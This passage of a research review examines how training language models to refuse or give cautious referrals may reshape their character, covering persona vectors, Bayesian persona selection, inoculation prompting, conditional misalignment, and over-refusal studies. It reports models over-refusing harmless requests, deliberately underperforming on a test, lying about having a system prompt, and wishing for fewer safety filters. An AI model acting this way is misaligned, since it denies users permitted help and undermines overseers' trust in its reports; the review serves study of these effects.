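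Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. They also raise a less interesting explanation for some of the effect. The hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal by itself, so the steering may mostly have prevented that damage. They ran each setting once, and they didn't train any model to refuse more. Still, their results are a reason to measure refusal and character separately in any experiment on cautious training, because a change in one can look like a change in the other.

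Refusal can also interfere with the measurement. Zeng and colleagues couldn't build a vector for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil answers they needed. When they took the vector from a version someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous and added it to the original model, that model did give evil answers. A model with heavy refusal training might similarly refuse to play an evasive or self-serving character, and researchers could wrongly conclude that it has no such trait. They would do better to build the vectors before refusal training begins and use the same vectors to measure the model afterwards.

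## What a cautious answer implies about the character giving it

Persona vectors can show that training has changed a model's character, but they don't explain why a particular set of answers changes it in one direction rather than another. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic proposed an explanation in February 2026 called the persona selection model, a more precise version of the hypothesis in Carlsmith's talk. They argue that a language model learns to imitate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and machines, while it learns to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Fine-tuning on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

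On this view, a developer should ask whether a training answer is the right reply and also what people would think of a person who gave it. If a man asked a friend for a few lines to read over his dog's grave and the friend only told him to see a therapist, he might well conclude that the friend didn't want to be involved.

### Two advisers and a referral

Marks and colleagues describe training as updating a probability distribution over characters, with each training example as evidence. This is Bayes' rule. For a user's message $x$, a training answer $y$ and a character $c$,

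$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{p(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(y \mid x, c')\,P(c')},$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability, before the example, that the Assistant has character $c$, and $p(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability that such a character would answer $x$ with $y$. The formula is an idealization. Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning as nothing more than this kind of updating is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

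We can apply the formula to the therapist rule using invented numbers. Suppose the Assistant is either a caring adviser, who refers people to a therapist when that would help them, or a self-protective one, who does so to avoid blame. Before training, the chance that the Assistant is self-protective is 10%.

In one training conversation, a widow says that she hasn't slept properly for weeks and can't work, and the answer refers her to a therapist. The self-protective adviser would do this with probability 0.95 and the caring one with probability 0.90. The chance of a self-protective Assistant becomes

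$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 10.5\%,$$

so it barely moves. The man with the dead dog gets the same referral, but it doesn't suit him. The self-protective adviser would still give it with probability 0.90, while the caring one would do so with probability 0.05, and the chance rises to 67%. Now suppose the prompt instructs the adviser to refer anyone who mentions grief. Both advisers would probably comply, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95, and the chance stays at about 10%.

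The referral can have exactly the same wording in all three cases. According to this account, nearly all the damage from a defensive rule comes from the conversations where it misfires. If the training set contains $n$ referrals, of which $m$ misfire, and each counts as separate evidence, the odds of a self-protective Assistant are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^{n-m} \times \left(\frac{0.90}{0.05}\right)^{m}.$$

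After ten referrals, the chance is 16% if all were suitable, 76% if one was unsuitable and 98% if two were. One unsuitable referral has as much effect as about 53 suitable ones. If the prompt states the rule, ten referrals raise the chance only to 13%, however many are unsuitable.

Ordinary helpful answers have the opposite effect. Suppose another training answer gives a grieving man the lines he asks for. The caring adviser would do this with probability 0.95 and the self-protective one with probability 0.10, so the answer divides the odds favoring the self-protective adviser by 9.5. Two such answers more than cancel one misfire. The size of the effect depends entirely on these invented numbers, but the example suggests that a few misfires among many good answers need not do much harm.

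The totals shouldn't be taken literally. By this formula, even a hundred suitable referrals in a row would raise the chance to 96%, because a caring adviser would have left out a few. Real training sets contain thousands of similar examples, and later ones add less evidence than the first. The calculation is more useful for comparing two datasets than for predicting the effect of one.

The comparison should also include a third character, a caring adviser who would rather help the man but is bound by a policy to refer him. Suppose the initial chances are 10% for the self-protective adviser, 10% for the policy-bound one and 80% for the caring adviser who is free to choose. If the policy-bound adviser, like the self-protective one, refers the man with probability 0.90, the chances after a referral are 41%, 41% and 18%. The referral makes the free adviser less likely but doesn't help distinguish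 the other two, because both were equally likely to make it.

Whether training on a cautious answer favors a policy-bound character or a self-protective one depends partly on how common each is in human writing, which includes many clerks and call-center workers following policies they didn't write. It also depends on the answer's wording. "I'm only allowed to suggest a therapist here, and I'm sorry that isn't what you asked for" is more likely to come from someone bound by a policy than from someone using one to protect themselves. A policy-bound Assistant would resemble the box-ticking self-image in Anthropic's announcement and would be less worrying than a self-protective one.

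The essay *llms roleplay characters* describes something similar in existing assistants. It argues that most companies want an assistant that is cheerful, helpful and unwilling to hurt the company's image, and leave the model to infer what kind of person acts like that. The result, it says, is a character who always talks in a customer-service voice. This is a plausible guess about where mild defensive training leads, though it is based on impression rather than experiment.

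On this account, training a model to be cautious could also improve its character. Evans, of the insecure-code team, told Qureshi (2026) in an interview that he would expect narrow training on really ethical behavior to generalize to other ethical behavior. A referral that explains why a doctor could help and offers to find one nearby takes some effort, so a caring adviser might be more likely to give it than a self-protective one. Training on such referrals would then make a self-protective Assistant less likely.

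### Confidential prompts and denied emotions

Marks and colleagues give two examples that come close to defensive training, though they don't discuss referrals. In one, a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential when the prompt contains an instruction to do so. The model could learn to answer "I do not have a system prompt" or "I'm sorry, I cannot disclose the contents of my system prompt." Both answers keep the prompt confidential, but the denial is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the denial would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, and they recommend the open refusal.

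Marks and colleagues' other example is a model trained to say that it has no emotions. If a warm and personable human said this, most people would suspect they were hiding something, and Marks and colleagues expect a model to draw a similar conclusion about the Assistant. Training the Assistant to be eager even with abusive users could likewise suggest that it is frustrated and lying about it, though they hope the lying would extend only to white lies. They can't predict how a model would be affected by training on a stock reply that AI emotions are uncertain, because hardly any character in human writing talks that way. They suggest that a developer who wants such a reply should first teach the model that assistants learn to give it, and why.

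Marks and colleagues report no experiment that tests these predictions. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measures how often 115 models deny having experiences or preferences, and argues that training models to deny these makes them unreliable reporters of their own states. It does not measure whether the models that deny most are also less honest about other things.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) has more direct evidence. When its experiments suppressed internal features related to deception and role-play, the models' outputs nearly always included claims of being conscious. Amplifying the features made these claims much less common. The same features also affected accuracy on unrelated factual questions, so a denial of experience may share some internal processing with other falsehoods, which would fit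 the prediction about emotions. But the experiments changed features in an already trained model, so they can't show that learning the denial made it more deceptive.

Marks and colleagues also describe how a model could learn to give a false denial without acquiring a dishonest character. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge goes up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone mentions those Olympics, in which case neither character lies.

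The same could happen with the tenant who asks about her deposit. A model trained to tell her "I have no information on that" might switch to a character who knows no tenancy law. Its answer would still mislead her, but the model might remain honest about a mistake in a spreadsheet. An experiment on false claims of ignorance would therefore need to check the model's activations for the knowledge it claims to lack, as well as count lies on other tasks.

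### Changing what an answer implies

If an answer matters in training because of what it implies about the Assistant, a developer can reduce the harm by changing the request. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompt, then leaves it out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to be a bully.

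Two teams introduced the method in October 2025 in papers with the same main title. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used it on coding data that trains a model to pass a known test without solving the problem. In the training prompts, they explicitly asked for code that works only on the test case. They suggest choosing the instruction that most reliably makes the original model misbehave. This fits the Bayesian account well. If almost any character would follow an instruction, all the values of $p(y \mid x, c)$ are nearly equal, so the answer carries little information about character.

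In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested with no system prompt, or with one asking for a helpful and honest assistant, the models did not show emergent misalignment. This technique, called inoculation, also cut misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's study of reward hacking in production training.

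Nadaf found that the request had a much weaker effect in Qwen2.5-14B. He compared the first step of training on insecure code with the first step on identical code that the user had requested for teaching. The unrequested code moved the model further toward misaligned answers on 69% of groups of test prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift that both kinds of data produced. After full training, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time with unrequested code and 4.5 to 8.0% with requested code, the reverse of what the persona selection model predicts. This is weak evidence against the account, because the rates are low and the result comes from one model, but a stated purpose evidently doesn't always protect a model.

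Inoculation is of limited use for defensive rules because it is meant for behavior that a developer doesn't want. It stops the behavior from appearing unless someone asks for it. If a company trains a model with "Refer anyone who is upset to a therapist" in the prompt and then deletes the instruction, the referrals may disappear too. To keep them, the company has to leave the instruction in the prompt, and then it might not need the training.

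### Conditional misalignment

Inoculation also sometimes protects less completely than ordinary tests suggest. Tan and colleagues could easily bring out the misalignment in their models with prompts such as "You are evil", and to some extent with prompts that merely mentioned writing insecure or secure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a systematic search for such triggers. The paper calls misalignment conditional when it appears only in response to prompts that resemble something in the training.

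One of their experiments reused the teaching version of the insecure-code data, which had seemed to leave models unaffected. GPT-4.1 again gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. For example, when asked about gender roles, it replied that women belong in the kitchen. A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

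Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The model became misaligned under some benign prompts, including one that asked it to be truth-seeking. In another experiment, they trained models on the personal details that match Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Most of the models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but they nearly always did with the training instruction and often did with the opposite one, "Never adopt any unexpected characters." The results varied a lot between training runs. When a different inoculation prompt was used in training, only very similar wording led the models to claim to be Hitler.

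Diluting bad examples with good ones can also leave misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad examples. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Retraining on good examples worked better. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time even when the prompt resembled the coding data, though this was about ten times its rate on ordinary prompts.

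These results complicate the explanation that inoculation works by making bad behavior innocent. If the request had fully explained the insecure code, a teacher's note wouldn't bring out sexism. It seems that GPT-4.1 partly learned to be a bad character when someone mentions a class. This is consistent with the persona selection model, which allows the Assistant's character to vary with context, but we wouldn't predict it from the school-play analogy.

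The effect was weaker under conditions closer to Anthropic's production training, where a model learns from its own answers and reasons before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for false answers. With that prompt, the model later gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training data and 11.6% if it had written the data itself. When it had written the data itself, prompts that were similar to the training prompt or opposite to it had no effect. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much conditional misalignment remains in models like Claude.

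A defensive rule could have a conditional effect of the same kind. Suppose a company trains its model with the therapist rule in the prompt and later removes the rule. The model might admit its spreadsheet error in an ordinary conversation but make excuses when a business's system prompt mentions sensitive topics. Researchers should therefore test the model with the original instruction, similar ones and ones that mean the opposite, such as "Don't refer people to therapists."

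In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict whether the referral habit itself stays confined to such a prompt. They trained two small models to show four behaviors, including sycophancy and a tendency to mention goblins, under 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. They measured how narrowly each behavior generalized by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. The further a prompt moved the activations, the more the behavior stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

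In one follow-up, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt just as it does by default. Sycophancy the model then learned under that prompt spread much further, and the gap between prompts fell from 26 points to 6. Similar training toward other characters also narrowed the gap, but by less, so closeness to the default is probably only part of the reason.

A prompt like "You are a supportive assistant. Suggest professional help to anyone who is upset" is presumably close to a model's default character. If so, the referrals might well spread to conversations without the prompt, even though the prompt explains them. The two-adviser example suggests that such a model wouldn't become much more self-protective. Caution could therefore spread even if stating the rule openly keeps the model's broader character from changing, and an experiment would have to measure both.

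### Testing the account

Some evidence supports the idea that character matters more than errors do. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on questions about health, careers and car maintenance. They compared incorrect advice with answers from an assistant instructed to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. The incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment in these models. The evil answers caused far more, though they did less damage to general knowledge. The extra misalignment isn't surprising, since evil answers are more harmful as well as more revealing of character. A more relevant finding for training in caution is that sycophancy and fabrication showed up more strongly than evil did in subjects outside the training. A fairly mild character fault can evidently spread, although Su and colleagues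 taught these faults openly rather than leaving the models to infer them from ambiguous answers.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the internal features behind misalignment to web documents, many of which were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. The persona selection model can readily explain this difference, because a story about a villain reveals little about the Assistant. But Vetter and colleagues note that the form of the answers or their machine-written phrasing may also be responsible, and the persona selection model doesn't account for either.

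In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose instead that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters apart, whether or not it also moves the Assistant toward a worse character. To test this, they had models play 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and rate moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning on insecure code and 73% after. Across four model families, the consistency of repeated answers fell by an average of 75%.

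A switch to a villainous character doesn't explain this pattern well. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played toxic characters, whereas most of the insecure-code models gave high ratings to almost everything. But much of the change also appeared after training on secure code, which raised the share of extreme answers from GPT-4o to 48% and cut consistency by an average of 60%, so some of the apparent collapse is a side effect of narrow fine-tuning in general. Costa and Vicente accept that a switch in character and a collapse could happen together.

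The two explanations lead to different predictions about the therapist rule. If the training selects a self-protective character, the model should make excuses for its spreadsheet error fairly consistently. If the training blurs the model's characters, the model might deny the error on one attempt and apologize at length on the next. Asking the same question many times would help distinguish the two explanations, but few of the experiments on persona vectors did this.

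Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character explains everything a model does. In one possibility they describe, the underlying model is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the characters it plays. In others, the model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant, or it contains a simple mechanism that selects which character to play. Even a neutral simulator could include a filter that blocks some kinds of output regardless of which character is speaking.

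A model that learned to refuse through a filter could refuse far more often without any change in the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues cite research showing that a small share of a model's internal features first appear after pretraining, and that these often concern refusal. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document on producing anthrax, with nothing to indicate a conversation with a user, it always changed the subject. This looks like a filter, though the Assistant's traits could also have spread to the rest of the model's writing. A referral is harder to attribute to a filter because it is ordinary advice in the Assistant's own voice.

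A more basic objection is that the persona selection model can explain almost any result after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not villains, so if training on it had left GPT-4o merely careless, one could have said that the account predicted this. A partial answer is that the direction of the change depends on which characters are relatively more likely to give an answer, not on which are most common, and a well-meaning expert would hardly ever add the strange security holes in that dataset. The 19th-century bird names are also very hard to reconcile with any other prediction.

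The objection is harder to answer for referrals because no one knows the relevant probabilities. If the caring adviser would refer the man with the dead dog half the time, rather than 5%, the misfire raises the chance of a self-protective Assistant only to 17%. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the account also doesn't predict how consistent the new character will be or how much of the model's behavior it will explain.

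Researchers can already make some predictions in advance. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the rate at which a model shows a trained persona outside the training subject closely follows the rate inside it. The relationship is approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a normal curve. Roughly the same line fits models from different families and of different sizes. A lower learning rate or shorter training mostly reduced the spread by making the model learn less, whereas fine-tuning only the later layers let it learn unsafe behavior well with less spread. This is useful for predicting how far a known persona will spread, but it doesn't reveal which persona the therapist rule would teach.

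To predict that, researchers could estimate the probabilities in the two-adviser example before training anything. They would describe each adviser to the original model in a prompt and calculate the probability it then assigns to the training answers. The ratio of the two results would replace the invented 0.90 and 0.05. They could publish predictions for several referral datasets with different shares of misfires, then train a model on each dataset. If the models' willingness to admit mistakes fell about equally across the datasets, or not at all where the prediction was strongest, the persona selection model would have failed a fair test.

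## What training toward refusal, and away from it, has been shown to change

The closest evidence on cautious training comes from studies of refusals, not referrals. Researchers have made models refuse more or less often and measured some of the other effects. When they increased refusals, they mostly checked whether models also refused other requests, so we know more about how caution spreads than about changes in character or misalignment.

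### A shared direction for refusing

Andy Arditi and colleagues made a strong claim in the title of their 2024 paper, *Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction*. Researchers find such a direction much as they build a persona vector, by comparing a model's activations on requests it refuses with those on similar requests it answers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several studies in which steering along such a direction changed how often a model refused.

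If every refusal depended on one direction, training a model to refuse in one domain could easily make it refuse in others. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports the effects of adding a general refusal direction to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open chat model, while it was running. The model's refusal rate rose from 35% to 90% on harmful requests about crime, but it also rose from 0.4% to 68% on harmless requests.

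Other researchers, including Joad, Hawasly and colleagues in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), dispute that there is only one refusal direction. Son and colleagues studied knowledge refusals, in which the model doesn't have the answer, and safety refusals, in which it has a reason not to give one. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In a set about finding a phone number, one question might name a person who doesn't exist and another a real private individual. Each of these is paired with a question that has nearly the same wording but that the model should answer.

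They calculated a refusal direction for each reason in six models and compared the two directions at the layer where they were most alike. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, the similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. They also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between the two, which sounds like stronger evidence. But for two directions of length 1 with similarity $c$, this component is always

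$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}},$$

so it adds nothing to the similarity, and even two unrelated directions would score 0.71. The similarity itself is high enough to show that the two kinds of refusal have a lot in common.

Safety refusals and knowledge refusals are only partly similar inside a model. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from a model's activations also detected knowledge refusals 80 to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals only 58 to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to refuse forms before the reason for it, which forms in the model's last few layers.

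The tenant who asks about her deposit might be told "I won't discuss that" or "I have no information on that." If the two answers depend on much the same mechanism, a company that trains its model to give the first might also get more of the second, replacing an honest refusal with a false claim of ignorance. The classifier results make this plausible, but they describe activations, and Son and colleagues did not test whether training on one kind of refusal increases the other.

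### Refusals in other subjects

Researchers usually measure overcaution with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Paul Röttger and colleagues released a set of these, XSTest, in 2024. Justin Cui and colleagues found with a later benchmark, OR-Bench, that safety-trained models often refuse harmless requests. A typical question is where to "shoot a good photo," and a model that refuses to answer is reacting to the word "shoot." Such tests wouldn't catch every kind of overcaution. A model that sent every tenant with a question about a rental deposit to a lawyer could still do well, because such questions contain no alarming words.

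Kasliwal and colleagues provide the clearest example of refusals spreading from one subject to another. They wanted to add refusals in one category at a time and leave the rest of the model unchanged. For each of five categories, they used fine-tuning to work out a change to less than 5% of the model's weights that makes refusal more likely. They then applied that change once, as a direct edit to the weights rather than through ordinary fine-tuning, and tested each edited model on unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The table gives the percentage of requests that Gemma-3-4B-IT refused, with the category each edit targeted in bold.

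| Requests | Original | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 63.9 | **92.8** | 85.0 | 93.9 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| Hate | 65.0 | 92.5 | **83.8** | 91.2 | 86.2 | 93.8 |
| Health | 10.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | **50.0** | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Legal | 30.0 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 70.0 | **75.0** | 80.0 |
| Sexual | 70.0 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 90.0 | **97.5** |

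Every edit raised refusals in every category, and some edits raised them in another category more than that category's own edit did. The crime edit raised refusals of legal requests from 30% to 95%, while the legal edit raised them to 75%. The sexual-content edit also raised refusals of health requests more than the health edit did. The individual figures are rough, because the benchmark has only 440 requests across 44 categories, the health figures seem to depend on just ten requests, and Kasliwal and colleagues ran each edit once. But the rises are so consistent that chance is unlikely to explain them.

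Kasliwal and colleagues include unqualified legal and medical advice among the content that a company might want its model to refuse, so some of the "unsafe" legal requests may be closer to the tenant's question than to a request for help with a crime. Refusals of plainly harmless requests rose much less, from 0.4% to between 1.2% and 11.2%, with the largest increases coming from the legal and health edits. The researchers had chosen the strength of each edit to keep these refusals below 10%, or 15% for health and law, so a developer who didn't check for them could get a much less selective model.

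The spread seems to occur because refusals in different categories use many of the same parts of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers selected the 20% of components that mattered most to refusal in each category. On average, about 73% of the components selected for one category were also selected for another, compared with 20% for random selections. Some of this overlap could come from the method, though, because the researchers used the same stock refusal phrases in all five categories.

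Ordinary fine-tuning might spread refusals less, since a training set can include harmless requests with full answers, and a model can learn from these when not to refuse. Son and colleagues offer some evidence that the order of training matters too. They trained three chat models on safety refusals and knowledge refusals, one after the other. When safety came first, the models refused unsafe requests well but lost a good deal of general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Models trained in the reverse order kept their abilities and learned both kinds of refusal.

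Son and colleagues suggest that safety training can broadly suppress answers when knowledge training follows it. But their safety data came from FalseReject, a dataset designed partly to reduce needless refusals. A simpler possible explanation is that training on this data last undid excess caution from the knowledge stage, which it couldn't do when it came first. If so, the lesson for developers would be to finish training with examples of the model answering harmless requests.

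### Which part of a refusal spreads

Two models trained to refuse exactly the same requests can still differ in how far their refusals spread to other requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. A typical refusal combines a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", with an explanation of the danger. Kim and Kim moved or removed these parts and kept everything else as similar as they could.

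When the refusal statement came first and the explanation second, Llama-3.1-8B went on to answer only 39% of XSTest's harmless requests. Moving the statement to the end raised this to 60%, and removing it raised it to 71%. In Mistral-7B the same three figures were 49%, 60% and 75%. One model trained with the opening statement refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. (Kim and Kim counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures to answer, so these figures cover more than flat refusals.)

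The models became slightly less safe. Without the refusal statement, Llama still complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in one test, but its compliance rate in another rose from 2% to 6%. When someone asked how to blow up a house, it warned of the danger and suggested licensed professional help for any problems with the home, so it seems that a refusal without the refusal statement can look a lot like a referral.

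Kim and Kim argue that a model connects the stock statement with superficial features of harmful requests, such as the word "blow", and then repeats the statement whenever those features appear. The results broadly support this, except that training on the statement alone did slightly less damage than training on the statement with an explanation. Llama answered 48% of the harmless requests after training on the statement alone and 39% when the explanation was added. The wording of the explanation also made a difference. Without the statement, Llama answered 80% of the harmless requests after training on explanations that named the dangerous act and 66% after explanations that only mentioned "this type of query".

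By analogy, a rule about mentioning therapists might spread further if every training answer opened with the same sentence about seeking support than if the wording varied, because a stock phrase is easy to learn and overuse.

Cautious training can also fail to spread at all. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on questions of which some had no answer. Half of the prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" in such cases. When the model was later tested without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, because it had tied the cautious answer entirely to the instruction. The Gemma edits had the opposite result. One difference is that this training gave the model an obvious cue for when to be cautious. A company that wants a referral habit to stay within one product might benefit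 from such a cue.

### A preference for doing nothing

None of these experiments measured anything like self-protection. Omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, comes closer. Decent people show it too, but it is what one would expect from an adviser who mainly wants to avoid blame.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared four chat models with 285 people. The questions included 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The models endorsed inaction more often than the people did. In two further studies, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. The second of these studies used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. In that study, rewording the questions shifted people's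 answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

Nine other problems set a person's own interests against the common good, such as whether to quit a job that the person hates but that helps a lot of people. The models made the generous choice about 99% of the time when it meant doing nothing (staying in the job), but about half the time when it required action. People made it about half the time in both cases. The models' choices look more like a preference for leaving things as they are than self-interest.

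In the last study, Cheung and colleagues tried to find where the biases came from. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with only pretraining, one fine-tuned for chat, and one, called Centaur, fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong biases. Cheung and colleagues write that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbot use. Maier made a stronger claim when Dolan (2025) interviewed him for *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, saying that efforts to align the model had "induced the biases documented in our paper."

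The evidence better supports the abstract's wording. Centaur shows that fine-tuning doesn't always produce the biases, so something about chat training probably matters. But this is one family of models, and chat training teaches many things, including how to follow instructions, what tone to take and what to refuse. The study doesn't show which of these is responsible. The pretrained version could also have looked unbiased because it answered less consistently, since random answers show no preference for inaction. To test the effect of refusal training, researchers would have to give two copies of the pretrained model the same chat training, with refusals included for only one of them.

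Fine-tuning may matter less for such biases in general than the Llama comparison suggests. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned each of two pretrained models separately on two instruction datasets. They measured 32 cognitive biases, including a preference for the status quo. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Both findings can be true, because fine-tuning might bring out a tendency that a model already had. If so, the same chat training could produce a strong omission bias in one model and hardly any in another.

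A newer benchmark, from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), does show large differences between chat models. It has two versions of each of 218 dilemmas, and the model answers yes or no to acting in each version. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend is waiting to be told whether to kill it to end its suffering. In the other version, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. Someone who wants the deer killed would say yes to telling the friend to go ahead and no to objecting. A model that says no to both is choosing inaction each time and has no consistent view about the deer.

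Eight models did this in between 6% and 55% of the dilemmas. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the 8-billion-parameter chat model did it 49% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter one 11%, so chat training evidently doesn't produce a fixed amount of omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it also said yes in both versions 23% of the time, so it was less biased toward inaction but not especially consistent.

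These percentages are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which models playing different kinds of moral philosopher disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on these and 17% on the full pool. A more serious problem is that choosing inaction always means answering "no", so the test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from the habit of saying no that Cheung and colleagues found. That habit would be a much more superficial effect of training on refusals. Lee and colleagues also did not examine how either tendency changes during training.

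So the omission-bias studies are suggestive, but they give only weak support to the idea that cautious training affects character.

### Training a model to comply

There is better evidence on training away from refusal. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from a fellowship program that Anthropic supports, tested several existing helpful-only models, including versions of three Claude models and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers then trained helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to see whether the same faults would appear.

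Some of the existing models were misaligned, though to very different degrees. One helpful-only Qwen model's answers to the eight questions from the insecure-code study included suggestions to commit crimes and wishes for world domination. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these were mostly wishes for fewer restrictions or safety filters so that it could assist people better. A wish for fewer restrictions is a more natural extension of compliance than a wish for world domination, but it might be just as dangerous in a very capable model.

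Most of the models also agreed with users who expressed delusions. The researchers suggest that a model trained not to refuse may also stop questioning what people tell it, even when it is absurd. In a test where a good arithmetic score would interfere with a goal it had been given, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly more often than the ordinary version. Most of the models kept helping with harmful requests even when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts.

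The result closest to Anthropic's worry comes from a test of care, in which a user mentions a breakup or a death and then asks about something unrelated. The ordinary models nearly always expressed sympathy as well as answering, while many helpful-only models just answered. A system prompt that emphasized compassion restored some of the warmth in the model the researchers tried it on. Part of the change may be stylistic, because the researchers' training data also included mathematics problems, which don't call for sympathy. Still, the change affects how a model treats people who are upset, and it appeared in conversations where nobody asked for anything harmful.

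The researchers' own models developed many of the same faults and generally became more misaligned as training went on. To check whether fine-tuning alone was responsible, they replaced the data that taught compliance with harmful requests with the same amount of harmless data. The resulting models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, so the compliance data seems to have caused at least the worst of the changes.

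This partly revises the conclusion from the insecure-code study, where a model that had learned to accept harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. The source of the answers may explain some of the difference. The researchers trained one Qwen model on the same harmful requests with answers from three different models, and the amount of misalignment varied. A reader who had run similar experiments commented that a neutral tone in the training answers led to much less misalignment than an obedient or enthusiastic one. This report is informal, but it fits the idea that a model learns from what an answer implies about the character giving it, since eagerly helping with a harmful request implies a worse character than neutrally giving the same information.

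Character training, which trains a model on a coherent description of its intended character, reduced most of the faults. The researchers described a character that helps with everything and endorses doing so, then trained models on questions about it and in some cases on invented documents. These models were less misaligned and more willing to follow a system prompt that told them to refuse. They still often agreed with delusions, and the ones trained on documents deliberately underperformed more often than before. They complied about as readily as the other helpful-only models, so compliance can't account for all the misalignment, and how a model learns to comply must also matter.

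### Why the reverse case doesn't settle the question

The helpful-only study shows that training a model on whether to refuse can change how it behaves when refusal isn't at issue. This supports Anthropic's worry, because one could reasonably have expected such training to affect only refusals.

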